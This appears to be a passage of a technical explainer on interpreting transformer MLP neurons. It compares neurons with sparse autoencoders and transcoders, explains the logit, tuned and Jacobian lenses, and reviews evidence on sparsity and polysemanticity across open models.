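| Input | the normalized residual stream | any activation vector | the MLP's input |
| Target | none, since it computes the output itself | the same activation vector | the MLP's output |
| Source of coefficients | the model's own neurons | a learned encoder | a learned encoder |
| Sparsity | usually no explicit pressure | a penalty or a TopK rule | a penalty or a TopK rule |
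| Column lengths | free to vary | usually fixed at 1, or part of the penalty | controlled as in an SAE |
| Error | zero by definition | usually above zero | usually above zero |

In the table, the MLP looks like a special case of the transcoder, because it reads the MLP's input and produces the MLP's output as a weighted sum of columns, with no error. Ye and colleagues use this correspondence to evaluate neurons with tools developed for SAEs. SAE columns usually have length 1 and MLP columns do not, so they also test a version in which they divide each MLP column by its length and multiply its coefficient by that length. This makes the coefficients comparable without changing any term of the sum.

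Unlike the other two, an SAE describes a vector that already exists. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the dictionary vectors has a large coefficient when the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. From that coefficient we can infer something about the stream's content at that point, but not which earlier layers wrote the bridge-related part. We can identify a source from a large coefficient on an MLP column, because the corresponding neuron has just added that column.

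For the same reason, an SAE's columns have no effect on the model unless someone intervenes. Deleting a neuron can change the model's output, but deleting a vector from an SAE's dictionary changes only our description of the model. To find out whether the model uses that vector's direction, researchers have to change the activation itself.

The researcher also chooses how many columns an SAE has, whereas the number of columns in an MLP is fixed by the model's architecture. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million vectors on the same activations, so each activation has three different decompositions. About 2% of the vectors in the smallest dictionary were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 65% in the largest. Gao and colleagues added a loss term and initialized the encoder differently, and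 only 7% of their 16 million vectors were dead.

Finally, the SAEs described here have no negative coefficients. A gated neuron can add its column or subtract it, as the Llama neuron for "John" does. An SAE would need two dictionary vectors pointing in opposite directions to do both. The sign of an SAE's column is therefore meaningful, unlike the sign of a gated neuron's column, which is a convention.

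### Sending a dictionary through the down-projection

An SAE can be trained on the residual stream, on an MLP's output or on the neuron activations inside the MLP. In the first two cases, its columns have as many entries as the down-projection's columns, so we can compare them directly. In the third case, the SAE's columns have one entry per neuron. Bricken and colleagues train on neuron activations, and so does *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which uses JumpReLU SAEs.

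To see what such a dictionary vector contributes to the residual stream, we have to multiply it by the down-projection. Let h be the vector of neuron activations, W the down-projection and e the SAE's error, so that

h = b_dec + f₁d₁ + … + f_M d_M + e

Multiplying everything by W gives

Wh = W b_dec + f₁(W d₁) + … + f_M(W d_M) + W e

The MLP's output is again a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with the SAE's coefficients in place of the neurons' activations. It remains exact as long as we keep the error term. (If the down-projection has a bias of its own, we add that to both sides.)

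Each new vector W d_j is itself a weighted sum of neuron columns, with the entries of d_j as the weights. The SAE therefore describes the output in terms of fixed mixtures of these columns. Dunefsky and colleagues note that SAE features tend to be dense combinations of many neurons, so even a few active SAE vectors can involve a large number of neurons.

Suppose an MLP has three neurons whose columns in W are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The dictionary vector (1,1,0)/√2 mixes the first two neurons equally, and W turns it into (0.71,0.71). The dictionary vector (1,1,−1)/√3 mixes all three, but W turns it into (0,0), which is possible because the columns are linearly dependent. An SAE could give this second vector a large coefficient, and a person could see a clear pattern in when it activates, yet it would add nothing to the residual stream.

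Errors in the neuron activations behave in the same way. An error of (1,1,−1) disappears in the layer's output, while an error of (1,1,1), which is just as long, becomes (2,2). The SAE's loss penalizes the two errors equally. In the smallest GPT-2, the down-projection discards at least three quarters of the dimensions of h, so the size of an error in h doesn't determine the size of the resulting error in the output.

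There is a good case for training the SAE on the MLP's output or using a transcoder, because the rest of the network receives only Wh. A dictionary for h has to use some of its vectors to represent differences in h that don't change Wh. But unlike a dictionary trained on Wh alone, it shows which neurons take part in each feature, though it doesn't give a simple account of any single neuron, because a neuron's activation may be a sum over many dictionary vectors.

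The vectors W d_j are easiest to interpret in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, where the MLP's output goes almost directly into the scores for the next token. For one feature in that model, f_j is large on the word "the", especially in writing about materials science. Its vector W d_j raises the scores of "magnetic", "coupling", "electron" and "scattering", which are plausible words to follow "the" in a materials science paper. In a deeper model, later layers also use W d_j, so its direct effect on the next-token scores may be only a small part of what it does.

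## What do an MLP's columns say when they are read one at a time?

The column that an MLP neuron adds to the residual stream consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so researchers interpret it by working out which tokens it makes more likely. In a model's later layers, these tokens often have a theme that is easy to name. Columns in early layers can be harder to interpret this way because they can act mainly through the layers that follow. Even when the tokens have a clear theme, the model may not use the column for what they suggest.

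### The first tests of keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* conjectured that keys, or input rows, capture patterns in the text, and that values capture the tokens likely to follow. It tested this on a 16-layer model with 65,536 neurons, trained on Wikipedia text. To test the keys, graduate students read the 25 passages that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons, and found at least one recurring pattern for every one of these neurons.

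The researchers ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly each value, or column, favored each token. They then checked whether the column's top token was the word that followed the passage that most activated its neuron. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the match rate rose to about 3.5%. That is low, but a match required the exact next word of a single passage, and a random guess from the vocabulary of roughly 270,000 tokens would succeed 0.0004% of the time.

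The top token matched the next word more often for columns that favored it heavily. Of the 100 columns that favored their top token most, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and for 46 the top token was the next word in at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest passages. One neuron in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and 92% of its strongest passages continued with that word, as in "owing in large part". For a neuron in layer 12 whose top token was "jail", only 4% of the strongest passages continued with that word. So some neurons in the upper layers work like a lookup table for the next word, but most don't, at least by this strict test.

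### From a column to a list of tokens

Researchers call the calculation behind these rankings the logit lens. A logit is a token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. For a single column, the calculation has three steps:

1. Take the neuron's column from the down-projection.
2. Compute its dot product with each token's row of the unembedding, which gives one score per token.
3. Sort the tokens by score and read the top of the list. For a gated neuron, read the bottom too, because a negative activation reverses the order.

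Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding rows (1,0) for "tea", (1,−1) for "coffee" and (0,1) for "rain". If the column is (2,−1), its scores are 2 for "tea", 3 for "coffee" and −1 for "rain", so it appears to be about hot drinks.

If the neuron's activation is 0.5, the column adds 1.5 to the logit of "coffee" and subtracts 0.5 from that of "rain", so the logit of "coffee" rises by 2 relative to that of "rain". Because the model exponentiates logits to get probabilities, this multiplies the ratio of the probability of "coffee" to that of "rain" by e², or about 7.4. Geva and colleagues call the dot product a static score, since it depends only on the weights, and the activation a dynamic coefficient. Their formula leaves out the final normalization, but they checked that their findings hold with it included.

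People more often apply the logit lens to the whole residual stream, to see what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The same arithmetic applied to a single column gives the column's direct effect on the output, meaning the effect it would have if no later layer responded to it.

### Columns that promote related words

A column may favor a group of related words without favoring the exact word that comes next. Geva and colleagues tested for this in the same Wikipedia model and in the 12-layer GPT-2. They drew 10 random columns from each layer, listed the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each column, and asked graduate students to find patterns that covered at least four of the tokens. One GPT-2 column's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". Another had "kg", "percent", "yards", "pounds" and "hours".

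People can find patterns in almost any list of words, so the researchers also made lists from random vectors with the same average and spread as the real columns.

| Source of the token list | GPT-2 | Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| Single columns | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole MLP outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The figures are the share of top tokens that the students could assign to a concept. The figures for columns and whole outputs exclude patterns of punctuation and very common words. Random vectors scored surprisingly well, but their patterns were poorer. In GPT-2, the students assigned 4% of the random vectors' tokens to a concept based on meaning, compared with 24.9% of the columns' tokens. In the Wikipedia model, every pattern in the random vectors' lists consisted of names.

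The students' task was hard because the lists came with no context and many tokens were rare words or fragments of words. Each list took 8.5 minutes on average. Geva and colleagues therefore think the true share of meaningful columns is higher. Even so, well over half of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no concept the students could name.

Whole MLP outputs were less readable than single columns, which supports taking the sum apart. It also means we can't predict a layer's effect by reading its largest columns and picking the most prominent word. Suppose one column adds 3 to "tea" and 2 to "coffee", and another adds 3 to "juice" and 2 to "coffee". "Coffee" isn't the top word for either column, but together they add 4 to "coffee" and only 3 to each of the others. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, the top token of an MLP's output differed from the top token of every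 one of its 4,096 columns in at least 68% of cases in every layer. When some column did agree, the token was a very common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

Geva and colleagues also asked whether columns work mainly by raising the right tokens or by lowering the wrong ones. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they looked at the 10 largest terms in an MLP's sum when the MLP moved the model's eventual answer into first place. On average, the most favorable of the 10 added 8.5 to that token's score, the least favorable subtracted 4.9, and the mean effect was +1.3. When an MLP moved a leading token out of first place, the mean effect on that token's score was only 0.1, so tokens seem to lose their lead mostly because other tokens' scores rise above theirs. In the last two layers, however, the terms had large negative effects on the leading token's score.

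### Turning up columns chosen from their lists

A list of tokens predicts what will happen if the neuron becomes more active. Geva and colleagues tested this by trying to make GPT-2 less toxic. They searched the lists by hand for columns that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", which took less than five minutes, and fixed the coefficients of 10 such columns at 3, a relatively high value.

On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Prediction in general became somewhat worse, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3. Blocking a list of banned words lowered the toxic share only to 46.9%.

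When the experiment instead used 10 columns whose top tokens an automatic toxicity rater had scored as harmless, the share of toxic completions fell only to 52.7%. The columns about safety reduced toxicity more, which is good evidence that their top-token lists carried real information. But the experiment held the coefficients at a high value on every token, which GPT-2 may rarely do on its own.

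### Why the logit lens fails in early layers

The match rate is near zero in the lower layers of the Wikipedia model. Early neurons may have nothing to do with predicting the next word, or their columns may affect the prediction in a way that the logit lens misses. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* suggests that the lower layers may not share the output's embedding space, and describes as naive its own assumption that they do.

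A column from an early layer stays in the stream to the end, but later layers read it, and what they add in response can affect the output more than the column itself does. Suppose an early neuron's column is (1,0), and the unembedding rows are (1,0) for "ing" and (0,1) for "tea". The logit lens scores "ing" at 1 and "tea" at 0. If a later layer reads the first coordinate and adds five times its value to the second, the column's total effect on the final stream is (1,5). The column therefore raises the score of "tea" by 5 and "ing" by only 1, although the logit lens ranks "ing" first.

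Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call the logit lens useful but "often brittle". They instead train a separate linear translation for each layer, which lets them decode any intermediate state of the stream into a prediction. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, this tuned lens predicted the output better and more reliably than the logit lens.

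But a translator that learns to match the final output may learn shortcuts. If a certain direction usually occurs in texts about tea, the tuned lens can learn to translate it as "tea" even if nothing later in the model uses that direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, makes this objection and reports that on problems with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to give the answer instead of that step.

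### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how the later layers respond instead of training a translator. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final residual stream for a small change in one coordinate at an earlier layer. For layer ℓ, the researchers compute

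J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The average runs over pairs of positions and 1,000 prompts. To read a column w, we multiply it by this matrix and then by the unembedding W_U:

token scores = W_U J_ℓ w

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves the column unchanged. In the example with "ing" and "tea", the Jacobian turns (1,0) into (1,5), and the J-lens lists "tea" first.

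Averaging separates what a vector generally makes the model likely to output from its use in a particular text. It can also hide effects that depend on context. If the later layer added five times the first coordinate in half of all texts and subtracted the same amount in the other half, the average response would be zero, and the J-lens would list "ing" again. The method also relies on small changes, whereas a strongly active neuron can make a large one.

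On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens and the logit lens gave closely similar results in the last several layers. The J-lens also produced readable content at depths where the logit lens did not, though its lists were still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

Later work suggests that at least some of this noise comes from the method. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the Jacobian is computed, mainly by treating the divisors in normalization layers as constants and splitting credit evenly between the two branches of a gated neuron. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens listed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not until layer 14.

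The researchers then deleted the direction for the unspoken middle step ("Japan" in this example) on 30 such questions. On nearly all the models they tried, accuracy fell much more with the R-lens direction deleted than with the J-lens or logit-lens one. This makes it hard to argue that early layers contain nothing readable. But the tests were on the whole residual stream, so they don't show that individual early columns become readable. The R-lens also had no advantage on the smallest models.

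Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace another part of the noise to certain token positions that distort the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor lists. In their preliminary tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

The J-lens doesn't always improve on the logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that it ranked correct answers lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. The replication fitted the J-lens on 30 and then 150 text sequences, far fewer than the original 1,000 prompts, although going from 30 to 150 made almost no difference. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes the J-lens as a potential standard tool for model auditors, but an imperfect approximation.

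### Unrelated triggers, one output

Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellows program, make the strongest recent case for reading columns in two posts on neurons published in November 2026. Much of the earlier research called neurons polysemantic based on the texts that activate them. Shone and Dunlap also use the J-lens to read a neuron's output vector and see what the neuron adds to the stream.

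The Llama neuron for "John" makes the same contribution in text about a password-cracking program as in text about a Gospel, though the two topics are unrelated. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a specially trained model to describe every neuron in this Llama model, and the descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on the paper's automated metrics. The description of this neuron covers when it activates and does not mention "John".

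Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the earlier annotation study, Geva and colleagues counted an average of 1.1 concepts per column in GPT-2 and 1.5 in the Wikipedia model. The results seem slightly at odds because the studies counted different things. The students in the earlier study recorded every pattern they could find in a list, including related ones, while Shone and Dunlap counted only unrelated concepts that a neuron added at the same time.

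The "John" example also raises the question of what counts as a single concept in the 1% figure. The program and the evangelist share only a name, so the neuron's output is one token but arguably not one concept. This hardly matters in layer 28 of a 32-layer model, where the remaining layers mostly need to produce the right word. It would matter more in a middle layer, where later layers might use the vector to look up facts about the particular John in the text.

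Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a column means the same thing in different parts of a model, by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They report that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If this is right, one can compare a column from layer 10 with one from layer 20 without translating between them.

The J-lens researchers found a compatible pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they compared layers by the similarities among different tokens' J-lens vectors. The layers fell into three blocks, and the similarities were stable across the long middle one. But rotating all the vectors together would leave those similarities unchanged, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a direction keeps the same meaning from layer to layer. Moving an output from one layer to another tests that more directly.

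### Facts spread over many columns

Shone and Dunlap report that we usually can't edit a fact by changing a single neuron, because many neurons have to change before the model gets the fact wrong. They also report that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. We can therefore still read the fact, but only as a collection of these concepts.

This limits what we can learn from one column at a time. If switching off a neuron leaves the answer unchanged, the neuron may still have contributed to it, because other neurons can compensate for the loss. Very many neurons can also contribute at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged.

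### Columns as detectors and steering vectors

A more practical test is whether neurons chosen by reading them are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons in open-weight models, based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions and J-lens lists. The selection used no further training or labeled examples.

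These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behavior.

Only the steering result is about columns, because steering uses the column itself. A detector uses only a neuron's activation, so a neuron with an unreadable column could still detect harmful text well. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts, and the comparison suggests that some of these built-in vectors are as effective as ones that researchers train for steering. Like the toxicity experiment on GPT-2, however, steering tests what a column can do when researchers, rather than the model, control it.

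### Similar lists, different effects

Two vectors can have nearly the same top tokens but play different roles in the model. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles from Anthropic, compared three features for the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?" All three had top tokens that suggested blue, but the texts that activated one of them, and the units it fed into, were not specific to blue.

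The researchers collected 10 groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behavior on the chosen prompt when they multiplied its activation by a negative number. They picked the groups for this property, so we can't tell how common the problem is. These were features rather than neurons, but someone reading a column's token list could make the same mistake.

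The list contains only the few highest-scoring tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. It omits the column's length, how often the neuron fires, what else is in the stream at the time and which later units respond. To claim that a column promotes "blue" in a particular answer, one has to change the neuron's activation on that prompt and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, other neurons may have acted as backup, as Shone and Dunlap observed for facts, so a fair test may need to change several neurons together.

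### Columns with no readable list

A column without a clear list of tokens may still do something important. The J-lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so it can't directly represent a concept that takes several tokens to write, or one that has no name.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates how much of the stream these token vectors account for by rebuilding activations as sums of J-lens vectors, typically about 25. The sums never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random vectors could. The rest of the stream contains information that the J-lens doesn't turn into words.

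They also measured how strongly the next MLP responds to different directions. They fed it a vector of length 1, measured the length of its output, and divided by the typical output length for a random direction. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors scored about 10. The columns of neurons in the preceding MLP stayed near 1 at every depth, so a typical column affects the next MLP about as much as a random vector does. The R-lens researchers found a similar gap in the later middle layers of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

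This result is compatible with the claim that neurons add readable concepts. Suppose a column of length 1 has a component of 0.3 along the direction for "tea", and the rest has little overlap with any token. "Tea" will top the list, though only 9% of the column's squared length lies in that direction. Several such neurons firing together could add up to a strong "tea" signal while their other components partly cancel out. The response measurement tests each column alone, so it would not detect this combined effect.

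Even a small readable part of a representation can strongly affect a model's answers. The researchers split Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of concepts into a readable part built from J-lens vectors, which held about 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, then swapped one of these parts for the same part of another item's representation before it answered. Swapping the readable part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, rescaled to the same size.

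For other tasks, the unreadable part seems to be enough. When the researchers removed the 10 most active J-lens directions at each position across a band of layers, the model could still classify a text's sentiment and extract answers from a passage about as well as before. It did much worse at translation and at questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. In another experiment, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense although "past" never appeared in the J-lens lists. The word did appear when the researchers asked when the events took place. So the model had been using information about tense that the lists didn't show until the researchers asked about it.

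A column that helps keep verbs in the right tense may therefore be important even if its list of tokens is unreadable. Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure doesn't settle how many such columns there are, because a method based on readable tokens can easily miss a second role that no token expresses.

### Reading a unit's input and output together

Some lists that look like nonsense become clear with more information about the unit. *Query Lens* (2026) extends the logit lens to identify the inputs that activate a unit as well as the tokens that the unit promotes. It also includes the indirect effects that the unit's output has through later parts of the model. The method is designed for sparse autoencoder features. One feature that the logit lens had translated into random symbols turned out to be about food.

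The same idea should apply to neurons, although a gated neuron has two input rows to read. For the "John" neuron, the input side would show two unrelated topics and the output side would show the name that connects them, so a complete description would have to include both.

*Query Lens* also proposes the Subspace Channel Hypothesis, that later parts of a model read features through subspaces that differ from layer to layer. This is compatible with Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, because a vector can point toward "tea" throughout the model while each layer responds to a different part of it. A column's list of tokens would then stay much the same from layer to layer, but the column could still affect one layer strongly and the next hardly at all.

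## When do the coefficients fire, and is the sum sparse?

People who call an MLP's sum sparse may mean that most of its coefficients are exactly zero, or only that the model could do without most of them. In most current language models, almost no coefficient is exactly zero, but the models predict nearly as well with only a minority of them. Whether a person can describe the texts that make a given neuron fire is a separate question, and researchers still disagree about how many neurons this is possible for.

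### Exact zeros

ReLU gives a neuron with a negative score a coefficient of zero, which removes its column from the sum. Swish (also called SiLU) multiplies the score by a number that is never zero, so it almost never removes a column.

| Score | After ReLU | After Swish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.27 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.14 |

In a gated neuron, the in score then multiplies this result, so a small gate value can still produce a large coefficient. For example, a gate score of −1 and an in score of −10 give a coefficient of 2.69, while a gate score of 2 and an in score of 1 give only 1.76.

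In ReLU models, counting zeros is informative. Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found that larger models have more dead neurons, which never fire on a large sample of text, and more neurons that detect particular tokens. They also found neurons that respond mainly to a token's position in the text. The coefficients of these neurons are very predictable but have little to do with what the text is about.

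Mixture-of-experts models produce exact zeros in another way. They replace each large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. The neurons in the other experts contribute nothing. Inside the chosen experts, gated neurons still almost never have a coefficient of exactly zero, so we have to ask how many of them the model needs.

### How many coefficients can a model do without?

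Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. In each layer and on each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the loss started at 2.00, a 2.9% rise would take it to 2.058, and the probability of the right token would typically fall by about 6%. That is a small drop, given that more than nine tenths of the terms were deleted. But the average covers all kinds of tokens, many of them easy to predict, so the model could become much worse at a rare skill without the loss changing much.

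The 92.2% also excludes the neurons in the model's shared expert, which is active on every token and which the experiment left untouched. According to inneratom-ai, counting them raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. This would fit a shared expert with about 512 neurons per layer, because (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared and chosen experts' neurons together, so that weak activations in the shared expert could also be removed, the model needed 12% of the neurons to stay within the same 2.9%.

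All of these figures depend on how the experimenter picks the neurons to keep. The most strongly activated neurons aren't necessarily the most important, so a better selection rule might need fewer. Setting the other coefficients to zero can also make the count too high. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have a coefficient close to −0.1 on every token. Together they add nearly the same vector each time, like a bias, so deleting them could substantially worsen the model's predictions even though none of them carries information about the text. Replacing each coefficient with its average would avoid this. The counts are therefore better read as upper limits on how many neurons the model needs.

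Tigges and colleagues also looked at single neurons across many tokens and found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its own 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If every neuron is in one of these ranges on 6% of tokens, about 6% of neurons are there on an average token, or roughly 250 out of 4,096. This is close to the 320 in the deletion experiment, though the neurons at their own extremes on a token need not be the 320 with the largest activations.

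### A smaller share, but more neurons

inneratom-ai turned the experiment around. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stay within it. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning that every token goes through the whole of each MLP.

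The share of neurons that a model needs fell as models got larger in all four dense families. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needs about 20 times as many.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
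| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The families span different size ranges, so the last column doesn't show which family's count grows fastest for a given increase in parameters. Part of the growth comes from depth. The largest Gemma 3 has 62 layers and the smallest has 18, so the count per layer rose about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600. Among the mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found a similar increase between two Granite models and attributed most of it to the larger model's extra layers.

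The fixed percentage is also somewhat stricter for larger models, because they usually have a lower loss. A limit of 2.9% allows an increase of 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.0. This probably explains some of the rise in the count, but it seems unlikely to explain a factor of 20.

A sum of 286,000 terms is fairly sparse relative to the 1.3 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3, since we can drop almost four fifths of the coefficients. But the model's residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, so we could write any MLP output exactly as a weighted sum of 5,376 independent vectors, and an average of 4,600 neurons per layer is hardly shorter than that. People usually want a sparse sum so that they can read the active terms one by one and learn what the layer did, which nobody can do with thousands of terms in each of 62 layers.

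But the count could rise for a harmless reason. Larger models may have more specialized neurons, as the extra token detectors found by Voita and colleagues suggest. A prediction might then use many narrow neurons where a small model would use a few broad ones, and each coefficient would be easier to interpret even though there were more of them.

### Far fewer neurons for one narrow task

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are enough to explain almost perfectly how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. This is compatible with the counts in the tens or hundreds of thousands, because the experiment measured something much narrower.

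The researchers used pairs of short sentence openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured only the difference between the scores of two forms of a verb, such as "are" and "is". They ranked neurons by their effect on that difference, using 300 pairs for each of four sentence types, then tested the selection on 40 new pairs. They fixed each remaining neuron at its average activation rather than at zero, so it could still contribute whatever the test sentences had in common, including the information that a verb should come next.

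So about 200 neurons account for the difference between singular and plural, and many others help make a verb likely at all. Someone investigating a specific behavior can often study a contrast like this and get a list of neurons short enough to read, though fully explaining a single prediction would take a far longer list.

The ranking method mattered here too. Arora and colleagues first used Integrated Gradients, a standard way to estimate each neuron's effect by gradually changing its activation from one sentence's value to the other's. RelP, a newer method that approximates the model's nonlinear steps by linear ones, gave a smaller set of neurons that worked as well. This supports the suspicion that keeping the strongest activations overstates how many neurons a model needs.

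### What the first surveys of triggers found

The older case against neurons was about what triggers them, and it used lists of the texts that activate them most. In the small one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater scored a sample of the model's neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. Cammarata explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a score of 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron did.

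OpenAI's *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023) used a language model to describe each neuron from texts that activated it, then to try to predict the neuron's activations from that description alone. About 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the paper's most generous measure.

Bricken and colleagues also gave a reason to expect neurons to have several triggers even in a model whose activations are as sparse as possible. Their example is a model with one neuron that is either on or off. Every text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature has a different next token.

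- If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly. When the neuron is off, the model has to guess among three tokens. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

A neuron that mixes A and B gives a lower loss, so training favors it. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time and still found polysemantic neurons. A sum with fewer terms therefore doesn't necessarily have coefficients that are easier to describe.

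A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to more than one feature, and this can have several causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, a possible cause in which the network has more features than neurons. Neurons can also be polysemantic because the features aren't aligned with them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, which produce the activations (1,1) and (1,−1). The first neuron responds to both features, even though the layer has as many neurons as features.

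### The estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the pessimistic view of neurons had been wrong. The evidence on language models includes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model. In these audits, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

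A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. The Llama neuron, for example, promotes "John" at its negative pole. A single pole can cover two cases, because two different sign combinations of the gate score and the in score give the same sign of activation. Gerstner and Schütze found that these two cases can have quite different functions.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends heavily on judgment calls. One is how weak an activation to include. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to related people and to MAGA hats. Including these weaker activations mostly adds related topics. Another is whether to count similar things, such as two similar idioms in different languages, as one job or two.

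The tools for finding triggers can also make a neuron look messier than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the text before the activation. In smaller samples that Cammarata checked more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a measured improvement, since the two studies used different models and criteria. The older study counted a neuron only if a written description predicted its activations well, while the new estimate relies more on judgments about whether a neuron's triggers belong together. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and doesn't think a single score is very important. He included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

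### Recursive generalization

According to Cammarata, most neurons that still look polysemantic result from recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new triggers during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two triggers that seem unrelated.

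If the neuron grew by small steps, its other triggers should be near the one we know, and we can look for them there. Under superposition, a network combines unrelated features because they rarely interfere with each other, so knowing one trigger would be almost no help in predicting the rest.

But people are good at finding connections after the fact, and with enough intermediate steps, almost any two topics can seem related. Cammarata's best answer is to watch neurons as they train, since the order in which triggers appear can be recorded. Another test would be to show raters most of a neuron's triggers and ask them to pick the missing one from a list. If they did no better than chance, the relationship would do little to help predict what the neuron does. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test the 90% estimate.

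### The car and dog neurons in InceptionV1

Cammarata also reconsidered an influential example from image recognition. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this as a sign that the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later layers could recover it.

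That interpretation requires some later part of the network to read the combination. Cammarata now reports that nothing does, and regards the connections as ordinary generalization. The original paper showed only one such circuit, and Cammarata knows of none published since. If no later unit reads the combination, this circuit is no longer good evidence for superposition, though other networks could still store features this way.

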